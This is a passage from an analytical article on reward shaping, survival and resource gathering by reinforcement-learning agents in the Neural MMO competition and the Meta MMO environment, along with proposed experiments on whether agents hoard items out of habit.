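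Saidinesh Pola, who came third, did the opposite, rewarding his agents with 0.03 points for giving something to another player and 0.01 for harvesting an item. They completed about half as many tasks as the winners' agents, but this doesn't show that generosity hurt them, because Pola also used a different network, with more memory and a way for agents to exchange information. The paper also doesn't report how often his agents gave anything away.

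Takeru's developers made the most informative comparisons but published no figures for them. Before settling on a reward, they improved considerably on the baseline by changing how the network received information and by disabling gifts. Results improved again when they removed the organisers' bonuses for recovering health and moving in varied directions. Adding specific bonuses for attacking or harvesting did not produce significantly better results, even though many of the test tasks involved gathering.

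They also penalised agents for attacking players, hoping the agents would live longer. This made no significant difference to the completion rate, which suggests that needless aggression was not a major cause of failure. But the penalty may have been too small to change the agents' behaviour, or the attacks may have been useful often enough to offset the risk.

Mori's developer, Kun Zhang, meant to penalise death, but a coding error gave agents a 0.02-point bonus for dying, which seemed to help. He also found that results depended heavily on the random seed. When the organisers retrained the top five entries, only Mori did not quite match its original performance, and they attributed this to the seed. Two entries with different rewards could therefore score differently by chance.

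Reward shaping also makes a surviving habit harder to interpret. Yao Feng's agents earned the gold bonus in training even when their task was to reach a tile, but the final counted only completed tasks. If an agent still piled up gold on its way to the tile in the final, the habit would have outlasted its reward. But because the designer had rewarded that behaviour directly, this would not show that playing many games produces such habits without such a bonus.

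A cancelled track of the competition could have provided a better comparison. According to the rules on AIcrowd's *NeurIPS 2023* page, its entrants could change the training tasks and their rewards but not the network or the learning algorithm. If two entries had used the same rewards but only one had included tasks that penalised hoarding, any difference in hoarding would have been much easier to explain. The organisers effectively had to drop the track after losing most of the computing support they had been promised.

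### Living longer and completing more tasks

Across 86 entries in the first stage, those whose agents lived longer on average generally completed more tasks, with a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. This correlation alone does not show that the best entries had learned a general habit of securing food and equipment that helped with everything else.

But the correlation has simpler explanations. A dead agent can't make further progress, and many tasks, such as harvesting 20 items or reaching level 10 in a skill, take a long time. Better training may also have improved survival and task performance separately. Acquisition could contribute to both, because food and armour keep an agent alive and many tasks require items, but the correlation doesn't show how much acquisition was necessary.

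Agents that survive longer do not always achieve more. In the 2021 experiments, Suarez and colleagues compared trained agents that could only forage with others that could also fight. Each type played among copies of itself on small maps. The foragers survived for 132 steps on average and the fighters for 52, but the fighters scored higher on achievement, 3.35 to 2.08. That score included points for defeating players and obtaining armour, which the foragers could not do.

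A researcher could separate gathering from survival by comparing agents that lived equally long, such as those still alive halfway through an episode. If agents whose task was to reach a tile carried as many goods as agents with item tasks, that would suggest that they gathered regardless of their task. If they carried far less, their gathering would seem to depend on the task.

### Why strong agents do worse among their copies

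Takeru completed 17.09% of tasks when it controlled every agent and 25.21% in the final, where it played among rivals. Choe and colleagues explain that strong opponents can hinder an agent, so a strong policy scores lower when it plays against itself. When Takeru controlled every agent, each one faced 127 equally capable competitors. In the final, each faced only 13 copies of itself, and most of the other opponents were weaker.

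Two scripted programs from 2021, a forager and a fighter, illustrate the effect. Both used the same method to find food, but the fighter also attacked agents it judged weaker and fled from stronger ones. On small maps where each program competed only with its own copies, foragers lived for 252 steps and fighters for 77, because the fighters' ability to attack made their world more dangerous. That same ability helped them when different programs competed in the same world. There, the fighters had a skill rating of 1500 and the foragers 900, on a scale where a lead of 100 points means winning 95% of the time.

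Competition over supplies could have a similar effect without any fighting. Two of the 63 test tasks require an agent to harvest 20 whetstones, which melee fighters use as ammunition. With 128 agents and randomly assigned tasks, about four agents would have one of these tasks at any time, and together they would need about 80 whetstones. If all 128 agents harvested 20 each regardless of their task, they would take 2,560. Agents that gathered far more than their tasks required could prevent copies of themselves from finishing theirs.

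A large gap between the two scores might therefore reflect over-gathering, but there is no evidence of this so far. Agents also need ammunition for defence and for other tasks, and strong agents may kill one another more often. Counting harvests and deaths separately in the two settings would show which mattered more.

The strength of the opposition can't explain all of the gap either. Jimyhzhu finished fifth of the nine entries in the final, so it met as many stronger policies as weaker ones, yet its completion rate was 24% higher there than when it played among copies of itself. Different policies may look for different resources or go to different parts of the map, as the populations did in 2019, and so compete less than copies do. They may also sell a wider variety of goods on the market. Or the maps in the final may have been easier. The first test used only four, and Takeru's developers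 noticed that completion rates varied considerably between maps.

### Switching parts of the game off

The 2024 paper introduced Meta MMO, a version of the environment in which researchers can turn off systems such as foraging, combat or trade. This could make objects useless without changing how they look. If combat is off, for instance, a spear has little use except to be sold, and if trade is off too, it has no use at all. The policy also receives information about which systems are on, so it could in principle learn to ignore spears when they are useless.

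Choe and colleagues trained a single policy on five small games and watched it play two of them. In King of the Hill, where agents had to find food and water, teammates spread out to forage. In Sandwich, which had no foraging, they instead stayed in tight groups to fight.

This is modest evidence against a rigid foraging habit. But the policy had practised both games, so it could have learned a separate formation for each. Sandwich also had a deadly fog that pushed agents towards the centre, which would have kept them closer together whatever they had learned about food.

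A second experiment compared a policy trained on three full games with policies trained on only one. After similar amounts of practice at a given game, the broadly trained policy did better at survival and team battles and about as well on the 63 tasks, where even the best version completed fewer than 16%. But the standard training code, much like Yao Feng's, adds bonuses for experience, combat strength and gold to the task reward, so these agents had a direct incentive to get richer even in the survival game.

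Researchers could use King of the Hill to test whether agents hold ground out of habit. A team wins that game by seizing the centre tile and defending it for a set time, whereas the tile has no special value in Team Battle. Researchers could run a policy trained only on King of the Hill in Team Battle and measure whether its agents stay on the centre tile longer than those of a policy trained on Team Battle. The trained policies for both games are public.

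However, Meta MMO identifies each of these games to the policy with a hash, an essentially arbitrary code computed from the text of the game's reward function. A policy that had never played Team Battle could not infer from this code that the centre had lost its value, so it might guard the tile because it was confused about the goal. A policy trained on both games would recognise the code, but it would also have practised leaving the tile alone.

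The 2023 tasks avoid part of this problem because the language model turns similar task code into similar inputs. A researcher could take the existing task of reaching the tile at row 80, column 80, and write a version that counts only if the agent arrives with an empty inventory. An agent that had gathered items on the way could still succeed, because agents can destroy items they carry. The policy might not understand the new condition, so the researcher would first have to check that it could follow similar conditions unrelated to possessions.
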